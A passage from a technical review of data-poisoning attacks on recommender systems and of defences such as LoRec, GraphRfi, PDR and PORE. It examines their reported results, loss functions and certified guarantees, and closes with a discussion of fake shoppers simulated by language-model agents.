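A second problem is that the margins in the table may be variances rather than standard deviations, which would make the smaller differences less reliable. For the undefended recommender under the DP attack on Games, the table gives a hit ratio of 0.458 ± 0.070 and a T-NDCG score of 0.113 ± 0.005, so the margins are 15% and 4% of the scores. Both scores describe the same items on the same lists, so they should vary by similar proportions from one run to the next. If the margins are variances, their square roots give standard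 deviations of 58% and 63% of the scores, which are similar. The other three attacks on Games show the same pattern. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, a later paper from the same group that explicitly reports standard deviations, the proportions match without taking square roots.

If this reading is right, the undefended result for DP on Games has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so GraphRfi's apparent increase from 0.458% to 0.506% could easily be chance. So could its increase on MIND. GraphRfi failed to help against DP, but these results don't show that it made the attack worse. LLM4Dec's lead over StDenoise on Games, 0.319% against 0.334%, is also too small to mean much. LoRec's advantage is much larger and appears in every test, so it is unlikely to be chance.

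### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed one part of LoRec at a time and tested each reduced version on the Games and Arts datasets under the bandwagon and DP attacks. All three versions still did better than every older defence.

The version of LoRec without the recommender's signals is LLM4Dec, whose figures are in the table above. Under the DP attack, dropping these signals raised exposure from 0.103% to 0.319% on Games and from 0.440% to 0.790% on Arts. LLM4Dec also uses Llama 2's embedding differently, which may explain some of the increase, but the recommender's signals clearly account for a good deal of LoRec's protection.

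The results for LoRec without the language model appear only in a chart. Exposure under the DP attack rose, but it must have stayed below the best older defence's 0.334% on Games and 1.676% on Arts. A calibrator with no language model, trained only on bandwagon fakes, therefore beat every older defence against an attack it had never seen. The language model's general knowledge helped, but part of LoRec's ability to handle an unseen attack came from the recommender's own signals and the way LoRec turns scores into weights.

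None of the tests isolates the weighting rule. Zhang and colleagues could have shown how much the running totals add by keeping the calibrator and deleting the users it scored highest. Removing the entropy term mainly made the results less steady.

Zhang and colleagues also varied λ<sub>2</sub>, the weight on agreement with Llama 2. A small value was enough against the bandwagon attack, while a larger one improved protection against DP. The sizes of the terms in the loss suggest why. With |U| observed users and a tenth as many labelled fakes, the terms for one account have these weights:

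| Account | Weight of its label | Weight of agreement with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled bandwagon fake | 10/\|U\| | 0.91λ<sub>2</sub>/\|U\| |
| Observed user, including an undiscovered DP fake | 1/\|U\| | 0.91λ<sub>2</sub>/\|U\| |

When λ<sub>2</sub> is 1, the label for a labelled fake has 11 times the weight of the agreement term. The calibrator already learns from the labels what a bandwagon fake looks like, so Llama 2 adds little. For an undiscovered DP fake, the two weights are nearly equal, and the label is wrong. Raising λ<sub>2</sub> gives Llama 2's embedding more influence over how the calibrator represents that account, which can partly offset the wrong label.

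This makes it hard for a platform to choose λ<sub>2</sub> in advance. If it tunes the setting on attacks it can simulate, it will find that a small value works well and end up with less protection against attacks it has not thought of. The effect seems modest, though, as Zhang and colleagues report fairly stable results across the settings they tried.

They also found that larger Llama 2 models generally gave better protection than smaller ones, though again only a chart shows by how much. Llama 2 is far weaker than current models, so a newer model might well do better, but the embedding that LoRec uses may not capture all the improvements in reasoning.

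### Other recommenders, popular targets and accuracy

LoRec also worked with other sequential recommenders. The next table shows T-HR@50, in percent, under the DP attack. Each cell gives the results with no defence, with LLM4Dec and with LoRec. GRU4Rec is a recurrent network, which processes a user's history one item at a time, and FMLPRec filters noise out of the item embeddings.

| Recommender | Games | Arts |
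|---|---|---|
| SASRec with item text | 0.458 / 0.319 / 0.103 | 1.978 / 0.790 / 0.440 |
| SASRec without item text | 0.275 / 0.237 / 0.086 | 1.708 / 1.092 / 0.224 |
| GRU4Rec | 1.141 / 0.992 / 0.144 | 3.573 / 1.754 / 0.601 |
| FMLPRec | 0.143 / 0.104 / 0.071 | 1.471 / 0.436 / 0.328 |

LoRec reduced exposure by 50% to 87%. LLM4Dec was much less consistent. On Games, it reduced exposure by only 13% with GRU4Rec and 14% with the version of SASRec that uses no item text.

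The choice of recommender can matter as much as the defence. On Games, FMLPRec with no defence had a hit ratio of 0.143% under DP and 0.228% under the bandwagon attack, almost the same as GRU4Rec with LoRec (0.144% and 0.229%). On Arts, however, GRU4Rec with LoRec was clearly better protected than undefended FMLPRec.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks on popular items, which people see even without an attack. A defence that treated every buyer of such an item as suspect could reduce the item's exposure below normal. With LoRec, exposure stayed close to its level on clean data, which suggests that genuine buyers kept most of their influence.

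They report ordinary accuracy only for MIND. The table shows the share of users, in percent, whose actual next article was in their top ten:

| Defence | Clean data | Random | Bandwagon | DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.289 | 11.228 | 11.122 | 11.442 |
| LLM4Dec | 11.165 | 11.231 | 10.914 | 11.086 |
| LoRec | 11.327 | 11.293 | 11.183 | 11.287 |

LoRec caused no visible loss of accuracy, whereas LLM4Dec reduced it slightly in most cases. LoRec averaged 99.67% on the consistency measure, but improvements also lower this score. Under the DP attack, the undefended recommender scored lower on consistency than LoRec because its accuracy had risen, and it was right for about 240 more users than LoRec.

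These averages are reassuring for a news service but less informative about a shop, where user histories are a third as long and a wrongly flagged customer may be one of very few buyers of a product. Zhang and colleagues did not report detection or false alarm rates for LoRec, so we don't know how many genuine users lost influence.

### Weak attacks and shared targets

The attacks in these tests were not very strong. DP did the least damage of any attack on all three datasets, probably because Huang and colleagues designed it for recommenders that ignore the order of purchases. In their own experiments, it reached eight times as many people as the random attack. The Rev, random and bandwagon attacks were not built around order either. LoRec therefore faced unfamiliar attacks, but none suited to the kind of recommender it protects.

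Attacks that exploit the order of items in a user's history can have a much larger effect. *AlignPoison* measures exposure only among customers who have just bought one chosen popular product. On an Amazon dataset of industrial and scientific supplies, with fake histories making up 1% of the training data, its attack raised the share of these customers with the target item in their top 50 recommendations by 52.9 percentage points. Random histories raised it by 50.7 points when the target item came straight after the popular product, but by only 0.3 points when they left that product out.

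The recommender was generative, so the results are not directly comparable with LoRec's, but they show that the usual measure, the hit ratio across all users, can stay low even when an attack reaches half of a small but valuable audience. If 1% of a platform's users have just bought the popular product and half of them then see the target item, T-HR@50 for the whole platform rises by only about 0.5 points, which is roughly what DP achieved on Games.

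LoRec's tests may also have a leak. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the labelled bandwagon fakes promoted the same five items as the attacks under test. If they did, the calibrator could have learned to recognise those items. Because almost no genuine user has them, this would have worked very well against DP fakes in the tests, but a real platform could not rely on it because it does not know the target items in advance. GraphRfi also trained on bandwagon fakes and gained almost nothing against DP, which is some evidence against a leak, though GraphRfi may have been worse at exploiting one. Repeating the tests with different target items for the labelled fakes would show whether there was a leak.

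The experiments therefore support the conclusion that a calibrator trained on one simple attack can greatly reduce the effect of several others designed without knowledge of the calibrator, and that a language model improves the result. However, although DP was not used to train the calibrator, Zhang and colleagues were already familiar with it. They had used it to illustrate the failure of older defences, and knew while designing LoRec that they would be judged on it.

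### Later comparisons

*Improving the Shortest Plank*, from the same research group, is the closest thing to a follow-up. It tests LLM4Dec, but not LoRec, on 141,920 MIND users with two recommenders that ignore the order of interactions, matrix factorisation and the graph-based LightGCN. This time the labelled fakes came from the random attack, so bandwagon and DP were both unseen. VAT, the paper's own form of adversarial training, applies larger disturbances to users whose behaviour the recommender predicts well, because attacks affect those users more often. The figures are again T-HR@50 in percent.

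| Recommender and attack | No defence | LLM4Dec | APR | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, random (known) | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| Matrix factorisation, bandwagon | 0.169 | 0.083 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| Matrix factorisation, DP | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| LightGCN, random (known) | 0.056 | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| LightGCN, bandwagon | 0.149 | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.065 |
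| LightGCN, DP | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

LLM4Dec still reduced the unseen bandwagon attack, by 51% and 30%. But VAT did better against both unseen attacks, and APR did better against bandwagon even though it uses no labelled fakes or language model. In the LoRec experiments on MIND, LLM4Dec beat APR in every test. The ranking of these defences evidently depends on the recommender, and language-model detection is not generally better than adversarial training. The DP results add little, because the undefended attack reached only about 33 people with matrix factorisation and 9 with LightGCN.

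*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* repeats the LLM4Dec figures for matrix factorisation, so it is not a second measurement.

There appears to be no published independent replication of LoRec from 2025 or 2026, and no test of it with a newer language model. Recent attack studies cite LoRec but don't report how well their attacks work against it. *AlignPoison* reports results for two detectors, an older one for fake users and another that measures how far a history's internal representation lies from genuine ones, and leaves a systematic study of defences to others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, combine fake users with rewritten product titles but test no defence. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues repeats the claim that LoRec generalises to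 unseen attacks, but cites only the original paper as evidence. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could rerun the experiments with a current model and attacks designed for sequential recommenders.

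## Attackers who know the defence

The attackers in LoRec's tests knew nothing about LoRec. The DP attack's fake users were new to the calibrator, but the attack dates from 2021, three years before LoRec, so they weren't designed to get past it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs fake users to defeat it, so a defence that passes every test against unseen attacks can still fail against an adaptive one.

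In the attacker's nested problem, the difference lies in how the attacker models training. An adaptive attacker works on this version:

$$\max_{D_{\text{fake}}} \; E_t(\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_u w_u(D)\,\ell_u(\theta)$$

Here D is all the data, real and fake, and w<sub>u</sub>(D) is the weight that the defence would give user u. An attacker who ignores the defence sets every weight to 1, and may choose fake histories that would promote the target item well at full weight but that the defence gives almost no weight. An adaptive attacker takes this loss of weight into account when choosing the histories.

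Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, justify assuming that attackers know so much by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The assumption is plausible for language-model detectors, because Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues have both published their code, and both systems use language models that anyone can download.

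An attacker may know the recommender without knowing the defence. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) assumes what it calls the worst case, in which the attacker knows all the data and the model's structure and parameters, but it does not include the defence in that knowledge. Some papers also use "adaptive" more loosely. Swarup and colleagues apply it to bandwagon attacks, reasoning that these match the distribution of genuine ratings. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* applies it to campaigns in which fake accounts divide up roles over several rounds. Such attacks may be hard to detect, but an attacker could carry out either without knowing which detector the platform uses.

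Even when an attack is adaptive, the detector may have labelled examples of it, as it did in Lai and colleagues' tests of GraphRfi.

### GraphRfi forgets its suspicions

Lai and colleagues built an attack called MetaC, which assumes full knowledge of the genuine data and the recommendation algorithm. They gave it between 0.3% and 2% fake users, with at most 15 ratings each, and five randomly chosen target items. They used two datasets. YelpCHI has 38,063 users and 201 restaurants and hotels in Chicago, and Amazon Movies has 39,578 users and 71,187 products. About 20% of users on YelpCHI and 50% on Amazon Movies were already labelled fraudulent before the attack.

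Lai and colleagues gave the defender some help in these tests by assuming that the platform had correctly labelled 30% of the injected fake users and had labelled the rest genuine. With a 1% budget on YelpCHI, 114 of the 381 fake users would be labelled fake and 267 genuine. GraphRfi weights each user's rating errors by its classifier's probability that the user is genuine, so the harm from those 267 accounts depends on the probabilities the classifier assigns them.

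Lai and colleagues tracked the classifier's fraud scores during training. Accounts labelled fake kept very high scores, but the scores of injected accounts labelled genuine fell steadily and ended up close to those of real users. Their weights therefore recovered, and the accounts regained most of their influence on the recommender.

GraphRfi at first correctly rated the mislabelled fake users as suspicious, but further training undid this because its loss trains the classifier to match every label, including the 267 wrong ones. Early in training, a classifier probably learns only broad patterns, and mislabelled fake users fit those patterns much as correctly labelled fake users do. With more training, it can learn the mislabelled accounts as exceptions.

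Deleting the fake users the platform had identified did not reliably help. In some tests, the target items got as much exposure as they did with GraphRfi alone, or more. Lai and colleagues suggest that deletion also removes examples the classifier uses to learn what the remaining fake users look like. This is another argument for keeping suspected users in the data at a low weight.

MetaC promoted its targets more than any other attack that Lai and colleagues ran against GraphRfi. They give these results only in charts, but their numbers for matrix factorisation with no defence show how much full knowledge can help an attacker. On Amazon Movies with a 1% budget, the DP attack raised the target items' hit ratio in the top 50 from 20.0% to 44.5%, and MetaC raised it to 95.7%.

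MetaC may not have been fully adaptive, even against GraphRfi. The attacker knows the whole system, but the training loss that MetaC simulates, as printed, leaves out GraphRfi's fraud weights and classification loss. Lai and colleagues also say they did not try to make the fake users inconspicuous. If the code matches the printed loss, MetaC defeated GraphRfi without optimising against its fraud detector, and a fully adaptive attack might do more damage.

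### PDR treats labels as guesses

Lai and colleagues' solution is the Posterior-Detection Recommender (PDR), which allows for wrong labels. Each user starts with a prior probability of being fake, π<sub>u</sub>, which is 0.99 for a user labelled fake and 0.2 for a user labelled genuine. A neural network then estimates a posterior probability, q<sub>u</sub>, from the user's ratings, and the user's weight in the recommender's loss is 1 − q<sub>u</sub>.

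The network trains on this loss, written out here for the two classes:

$$L_{IP} = \sum_u \left[ q_u \log\frac{Q_f}{\pi_u} + (1-q_u)\log\frac{Q_g}{1-\pi_u} \right]$$

Q<sub>f</sub> is the sum of q<sub>u</sub> over all users, or roughly the number of users the network considers fake, and Q<sub>g</sub> is the corresponding sum of 1 − q<sub>u</sub>. Differentiating shows how the loss acts on one user:

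$$\frac{\partial L_{IP}}{\partial q_u} = \log\frac{Q_f}{Q_g} - \log\frac{\pi_u}{1-\pi_u}$$

Training raises a user's fraud score if the user's prior is higher than the share of all users that the network predicts to be fake, and lowers it if the prior is lower. On YelpCHI, that share is about 20% according to the labels, almost exactly the prior of a mislabelled fake user. The loss therefore hardly changes this user's score, so the user's resemblance to accounts labelled fake can determine it. GraphRfi's loss would push the same user's score towards zero throughout training.

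PDR also revises the priors. Once the network separates the two labels reasonably well, but before it has had time to memorise them, this rule applies at each update:

$$\pi_u \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0.95\,\pi_u + 0.05\,q_u & \text{if } q_u > c_2 \\ 0.95\,\pi_u - 0.05\,(1-q_u) & \text{if } q_u < c_1 \\ \pi_u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A prior that would fall below zero is set to zero. The thresholds start at c<sub>1</sub> = 0.4 and c<sub>2</sub> = 0.85 and become stricter as training continues. The printed schedule seems to have its minimum and maximum swapped, because it would raise c<sub>2</sub> to 1 after a single update, and no prior could rise after that. The intended schedule presumably lowers c<sub>1</sub> to 0.2 and raises c<sub>2</sub> to 1 in steps of 0.025.

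Suppose the platform has labelled a fake user genuine, but the network gives it a posterior probability of 0.96 of being fake. Its weight is only 0.04. Over five updates, its prior rises from 0.20 to 0.24, 0.27, 0.31, 0.34 and 0.37, and then stops because c<sub>2</sub> has reached 0.975. On YelpCHI, the first update is already enough to make the loss push the score up instead of leaving it unchanged, so the network's correct estimate now reinforces itself.

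The rule works against the defender when the network is less certain. Suppose a mislabelled fake user has a prior of 0.20 from its label and a posterior of 0.30. The network has raised the estimated probability that the user is fake, but the rule treats 0.30 as confident evidence that the user is genuine because it is below c<sub>1</sub>. Four updates cut the prior from 0.20 to 0.03. Training would then lower the posterior too, and the user's weight would rise from 0.7 towards 1.

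The same calculation suggests PDR should help less on Amazon Movies. About half the users there have a fake label, so a mislabelled user's prior would have to exceed 0.5 before the loss stopped pushing that user's score down. Under the intended schedule, a prior can rise at most six times, and even with a posterior of 0.99 it would reach only 0.41.

### How much PDR recovered

Lai and colleagues give exact figures for matrix factorisation with a separate detection network. The table shows the average percentage of users with a target item in their top ten (HR@10), with a 1% budget. "Fixed labels" means the same kind of detection network trained on the unchanged labels.

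| | YelpCHI | Amazon Movies |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| MetaC, no defence | 70.1 | 60.6 |
| MetaC, fixed labels | 33.9 | 56.3 |
| MetaC, PDR | 30.9 | 53.9 |
| DP, no defence | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| DP, fixed labels | 26.5 | 28.2 |
| DP, PDR | 25.2 | 20.0 |

On YelpCHI, the detector with fixed labels removed 74% of the exposure that MetaC had added, and PDR removed 80%. On Amazon Movies, the figures were 10% and 16%. PDR's uncertain labels helped on both datasets, but on YelpCHI the fixed-label detector already provided most of the protection, and on Amazon Movies neither version protected much against MetaC. PDR did far better against the DP attack on Amazon Movies, bringing exposure almost back to normal, so testing it only against DP would have made the problem look solved.

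These percentages are much higher than those in LoRec's tests, partly because of the data. YelpCHI has only 201 items, so a top-ten list covers 5% of the catalogue. Genuine users average 1.8 ratings each, compared with up to 15 for each fake user, so a budget of 1% of users can account for about 8% of all ratings.

On Amazon Movies, a randomly chosen product out of 71,187 should almost never appear in anyone's top ten, yet without an attack the five targets had an average hit ratio of 18.3% in the top ten and exactly 20.0% in the top 50. A ratio of 20.0% would result if one target appeared on every user's list and the other four on none. If so, this recommender shows nearly everyone the same products, and the hit ratio mostly reflects how many of the five targets are on that shared list. One target just above or below the cut-off could then account for the difference between 56.3% and 53.9%.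 Lai and colleagues averaged five runs but do not give the spread for these figures.

They also never tested PDR against an attacker who knew how it works, although their own standard calls for this test. They describe optimising MetaC against GraphRfi and plain matrix factorisation, then applying it to systems protected by PDR. The attacker in the PDR rows of the table therefore knew the recommender but not the defence. Those rows show how PDR performs against a strong attack designed for other systems, and an attacker who knew how PDR revises its priors could do at least as well.

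### What this suggests for LoRec

LoRec also labels undiscovered fake users as genuine, so it may have the same weakness, though nobody appears to have measured this. A calibrator that matches its labels perfectly would score a new kind of fake user as genuine, and GraphRfi shows that a real network can move towards doing so during ordinary training. LoRec's calibrator also had no labelled examples of the DP attack, whereas Lai and colleagues correctly labelled 30% of the injected fake users in their tests of GraphRfi.

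Other parts of LoRec might slow the drift. If the entropy term has the sign that Zhang and colleagues presumably intended, it makes an observed user's score settle at 0.25 without other evidence, close to PDR's starting prior of 0.2. Agreement with Llama 2's embedding doesn't depend on the labels. LoRec also keeps a running total for each user, so early suspicion has a lasting effect.

That effect would wear off eventually. On the platform in the earlier example, each update subtracts one point from users above the mean score and adds 0.258 points to everyone else. A fake user who starts with a total of 2 would drop to −3 after five updates above the mean, with a weight of about 5%. If the calibrator then learns the wrong label and the user stays below the mean, the weight returns to its starting level after 20 more updates. LoRec's low exposure figures under DP show that this had not happened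 on a large scale by the end of training. A longer run, or an attack whose fake users are harder to tell apart from genuine ones, might give a different result. Zhang and colleagues could check this by plotting the scores of undiscovered fake users throughout training, as Lai and colleagues did.

Apparently no one has published a test of a language-model detector against an attacker who knew about it. LoRec and SemanticShield were both tested only against attacks designed without reference to them. The agentic group attack made fake users harder for each of five detectors to catch, but those detectors look for statistical outliers, unusual connections or colluding groups, and none is described as using a language model.

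This leaves the main claim for language models only partly tested. Their general knowledge of which items belong together can help detect attackers who choose items without considering whether they fit together. But an attacker who knows that the platform checks for this has a reason to choose items that do, and can consult the same language model to find them. Experiments would have to measure how much promotion such an attacker gives up to look coherent, because detection rates on older attacks do not show this.

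### PORE: a guarantee without detection

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the field as a game of cat and mouse, in which each new defence stops existing attacks until someone designs an attack to break it. Even a defence that survives an adaptive test may have done so only because the attack was poorly optimised. PORE avoids this problem by proving a limit on the damage that any group of fake users up to a given size can do, without trying to identify them.

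PORE trains many recommenders, each on the histories of s users drawn at random. If there are few fake users, many of these small groups will contain none, and the attack does not affect the recommenders trained on them. An item's vote share for a user is the share of all the recommenders that recommend it to that user, and PORE shows the user the N items with the highest vote shares. A recommender whose group did not include the user adds no votes.

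The attacker in Jia and colleagues' proof knows everything, including the genuine ratings and the algorithm, and each fake user may rate every item in the catalogue. With n genuine users and up to e fake ones, the guarantee depends on this quantity:

$$\sigma = \frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} - \frac{s}{n}$$

It measures how far the fake users could shift the vote, adjusted for the groups they leave untouched. Each bracketed pair of numbers stands for the number of possible groups of s users.

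Suppose we want to guarantee that at least r of the items a user really likes stay in the list. To prevent that, an attacker would have to lift m = N − r + 1 other items above the r-th most popular of the liked items. Let a<sub>r</sub> be that item's vote share without an attack. Take the m other items with the most votes, and let B<sub>c</sub> be the combined vote share of the c weakest among them. When each recommender casts one vote per user, which is PORE's default, the guarantee holds if

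$$a_r > \min_{1 \le c \le m} \frac{B_c + \sigma}{c}$$

The division by c matters because the attacker must spread a limited number of votes across all the items that need raising. An earlier proof for a similar voting method, designed for classifiers, treats each item separately. When Jia and colleagues extended that proof to recommenders and tested it on ten million film ratings, a single fake user reduced its guarantee to zero.

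MovieLens-100K, for example, has 943 users. With groups of 200, each user belongs to 21.2% of the groups, so no item's vote share for that user can exceed 21.2%. Suppose a film the user would like has a 9% share, and the ten strongest other films have 1% each. To push the liked film out of the top ten, an attacker must lift all ten others above it, so the film is safe if its share exceeds (0.10 + σ)/10.

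| Fake users | Groups with no fake user | σ | Vote share the film needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0.057 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.219 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 24% | 0.66 | 7.6% |
| 7 | 19% | 0.90 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 9% | 2.03 | 21.3% |

The film is guaranteed to keep its place against six fake users, whatever they rate. With seven, the proof no longer applies, though the film might well survive a real attack. With ten, the guarantee would require the film to have a larger share than any item can have.

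In practice, PORE can't train a recommender on every possible group, so it trains recommenders on a random sample of groups, 100,000 by default, and estimates the vote shares from them. Jia and colleagues set the margins of error so that the chance of even one user getting a false guarantee is at most 0.1%.

### Certified numbers and a successor

Certified precision is the average share of a user's top ten guaranteed to be items the user really likes, and certified recall is the guaranteed share of the liked items that make the list. Jia and colleagues show these values in charts. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for PORE and for the successor it proposes, using its own split of MovieLens-100K. The column for no fake users gives ordinary precision and recall.

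| Measure and method | No fake users | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, PORE | 20.3% | 5.6% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Precision, successor | 20.9% | 8.1% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Recall, PORE | 17.0% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Recall, successor | 17.4% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 2.1% |

Without an attack, PORE's top ten contains about two films that the user likes. With ten fake users, about 1% of the number of genuine users, it can guarantee an average of only 0.15 such films. At most 15% of users are then certain to get even one. These guarantees cover the worst possible attack, so recommendations would usually be much better under a real one. But researchers commonly test detectors at this 1% level, which is already near the limit of what PORE can certify.

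The successor gains by assuming less about the attacker. It deletes each user at random with probability p<sub>n</sub> and each rating with probability p<sub>e</sub>, and assumes that no fake user has more than τ ratings, with τ = 10 in these tests. All the ratings from e fake users then disappear with probability

$$\left(p_n + (1-p_n)\,p_e^{\tau}\right)^{e}$$

For example, if p<sub>n</sub> is 0.9 and p<sub>e</sub> is 0.8, one fake user disappears with probability 0.911 instead of 0.9, and ten all disappear with probability 0.39 instead of 0.35. An account with many ratings is much less likely to lose all of them than an account with few, so the advantage shrinks as the limit on ratings rises.

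### What PORE costs

PORE loses little accuracy on film data. With an item-based recommender on MovieLens-100K, ordinary precision in the top ten was 33.1% for a single model and 33.3% for PORE. On MovieLens-1M, PORE lowered it from 27.0% to 26.3%. With Bayesian Personalized Ranking, another standard method, PORE raised precision from 35.0% to 35.2% on the smaller dataset and from 32.4% to 36.3% on the larger, though recall on the smaller one fell from 18.2% to 17.3%. These comparisons used groups of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than PORE's defaults of 200 and 500, but Jia and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack varied little with group size.

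The main drawback is the amount of computation needed, which grows with the number of users. On MovieLens-100K, 100,000 recommenders give each user about 21,000 votes, because each user belongs to about a fifth of the groups. On a service with ten million users, the same number of recommenders with groups of 200 would give each user an average of two votes, far too few for a useful estimate. Larger groups would give users more votes but would also be more likely to contain a fake user.

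A platform also can't use PORE to find out whether its current recommendations are safe. PORE calculates its guarantee from clean data, for the case where fake users are then added, and a platform that might already have fake users doesn't know that its data are clean.

PORE's guarantee covers only attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general, which is its most serious limitation for this subject. Jia and colleagues leave attacks that promote chosen items to future work. Even if one good film is guaranteed to stay in a top ten, an attacker could still get a promoted film into one of the other nine places.

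Their reasoning gives a rough idea of what a promotion guarantee would require. Suppose every recommender trained on a clean group recommends the same ten items, and every recommender whose group contains a fake user recommends the target. The target then stays out of the top ten only if more than half of the groups are clean. With groups of 200 users on MovieLens-100K, this condition holds with at most two fake users. If 1% of the users on a large platform were fake, each group could have at most about 70 users.

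A recommender might still learn something from 70 MovieLens users, who have each rated more than 100 films. But in the Amazon video game data used to test LoRec, 70 customers would have bought about 600 products between them, out of a catalogue of 33,243.

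## Fake users that imitate real ones

Detectors look for accounts that differ from genuine ones, so an attacker whose fake users behave like ordinary customers could get past many detectors without knowing how they work. Imitation mainly requires a good idea of how customers behave, whereas MetaC relied on full knowledge of the recommender. The attacker can make almost everything about a fake user ordinary, but the account still has to help the target item.

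### What the target item gives away

Suppose a garden shop has 10,000 genuine customers, and three of them have bought a certain brand of copper plant labels. An attacker adds 100 fake accounts that have all bought the labels. The fake accounts have also bought seeds, compost and trowels, in the same combinations as the three genuine buyers.

Let P be the distribution of genuine histories, Q the distribution of fake ones, and γ the number of fake users for every genuine one. The recommender then trains on the mixture M. Let Δ be the largest gap between detection rate and false alarm rate that any detector could achieve when judging one history at a time. Then:

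$$M = \frac{P + \gamma Q}{1+\gamma} \qquad\qquad \Delta(P,M) = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,\Delta(P,Q)$$

The left side of the second equation measures how far the attack shifts the training data. If no detector could tell fake histories from genuine ones, Δ(P,Q) would be zero and the mixture would equal P. The fake users would only add more data of the same kind, and the labels would gain nothing on average. So influence requires a difference that a detector could in principle use.

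In the garden shop, that difference is almost as large as possible. A detector that flags everyone who bought the labels catches all 100 fake users and wrongly flags three genuine ones, a false alarm rate of 0.03%. Choosing seeds and trowels carefully doesn't help the fake users evade it. But the platform would have to know that the labels were the target, which is hard because a large shop has thousands of products with only a few buyers each.

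Fake users are harder to identify when their target item is popular. If 2,000 genuine customers already owned the labels, flagging every buyer would wrongly accuse a fifth of the shop's customers. But 100 more purchases would also help such a popular item less.

The attack also leaves a trace across the group, because the number of buyers for the labels rises from three to 103. The recommender learns from those purchases to promote the labels, so the platform must have the evidence in its own data. But that evidence shows only a surge in demand, which a mention on a gardening programme could also cause.

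Small differences in the buyers' histories could help separate the two explanations. Suppose each buyer's history has some feature that is 1.05 times as common among fake users as among genuine buyers. One such history barely changes the odds that its account is fake. If the accounts are independent, these ratios multiply, so 100 accounts raise the odds that the group is fake by a factor of 131, while five raise them by only 28%. An auditor like SemanticShield, which judges one history at a time without knowing the target, can't use this combined evidence.

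Fake users who resemble the three genuine buyers promote plant labels mostly to similar gardeners. To reach people who buy lawnmowers, the attacker would need fake users who buy both lawnmowers and plant labels, and those would look less like genuine label buyers.

### Shoppers played by a language model

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, used language-model agents as the fake users. They called the attack Agent4SR, then renamed it AgentSA in the version published at the WSDM conference, *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each agent acts as a shopper who would plausibly like the target item, and also chooses, rates and reviews other products. The attacker has no access to genuine users' ratings. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from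 2024.

The tests used three small Amazon datasets, with 3,441 users for books, 2,700 for car products and 880 for pet supplies. The attacker could add 5% as many fake users as real ones, or about 172, 135 and 44. The table shows the target hit ratio in the top ten (T-HR@10), in percent, averaged over ten randomly chosen target items. Each cell gives the best result from any older attack, followed by the agents' result. The first row gives the share of lists on which an average product would appear.

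| | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average product | 0.28 | 0.32 | 1.92 |
| Matrix factorisation (NMF) | 18.86 / 18.91 | 3.20 / 6.18 | 11.60 / 9.34 |
| Neural matrix factorisation | 4.38 / 5.48 | 1.42 / 2.25 | 15.75 / 18.85 |
| Reviews and ratings, combined early | 0.74 / 1.12 | 0.28 / 0.32 | 2.32 / 2.69 |
| Reviews and ratings, combined late | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 2.05 / 2.10 |

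The agents did best in 10 of the 12 comparisons, though often by very little. They were more consistent than any older attack. The segmented attack, which gives top ratings to popular products and the lowest rating to its filler products, nearly matched them on books with NMF but reached only 2.02% with the neural version.

The two recommenders that also use reviews were much harder to manipulate. On car products, the target items got about as much exposure after the attack as an average product. The tables don't include hit ratios for a recommender that wasn't attacked, so they don't show how much of that exposure came from the attack.

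Fake users who resemble real fans of the target item may be more useful to the attacker as well as more convincing. When Gu and colleagues gave the agents random personalities instead of ones suited to the item, its exposure on the book data fell by 30% with both of the recommenders that use reviews.

### The missing test of a language-model auditor

Gu and colleagues ran two detectors, FAP and BayesDetector, on the fake users. FAP is the 2015 method called CBS in the SemanticShield experiments, and BayesDetector is a 2018 method that learns from labelled examples. Both had their lowest precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) and recall (the detection rate) against the agents. Gu and colleagues report these results only in a chart.

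Neither detector is a language-model auditor, so this result shows that imitation works against two older methods, but not whether it would work against a language model. Gu and colleagues also did not study whether the written reviews could be detected. Li and colleagues tested SemanticShield, and Zhang and colleagues tested LoRec, against attacks that did not involve language-model agents. Swarup and colleagues came closer by testing TH-GNN on reviews written by a language model, but TH-GNN does not use a language model to decide what is fake.

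An untuned auditor would probably struggle to detect the agents, because it relies mainly on finding purchases that don't suit one person, and the agents choose products to suit a person. If the same language model played both the shopper and the auditor, both would also rely on the same assumptions about what an ordinary shopper buys.

On the other hand, the agents' histories might be too tidy. Real customers buy gifts, replace broken things, and try a hobby for a week. An auditor could flag an unusually tidy history if it had learned how untidy genuine histories are on that platform. SemanticShield might learn this from its training on genuine users, whereas an untuned model could only make a rough estimate.

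A useful experiment would run both kinds of auditor on the agents' accounts and genuine accounts, at the same false alarm rate, and compare how many fake users each caught. It would need to include newer models as both agents and auditors, since a result for GPT-4o-mini may not apply to current ones.

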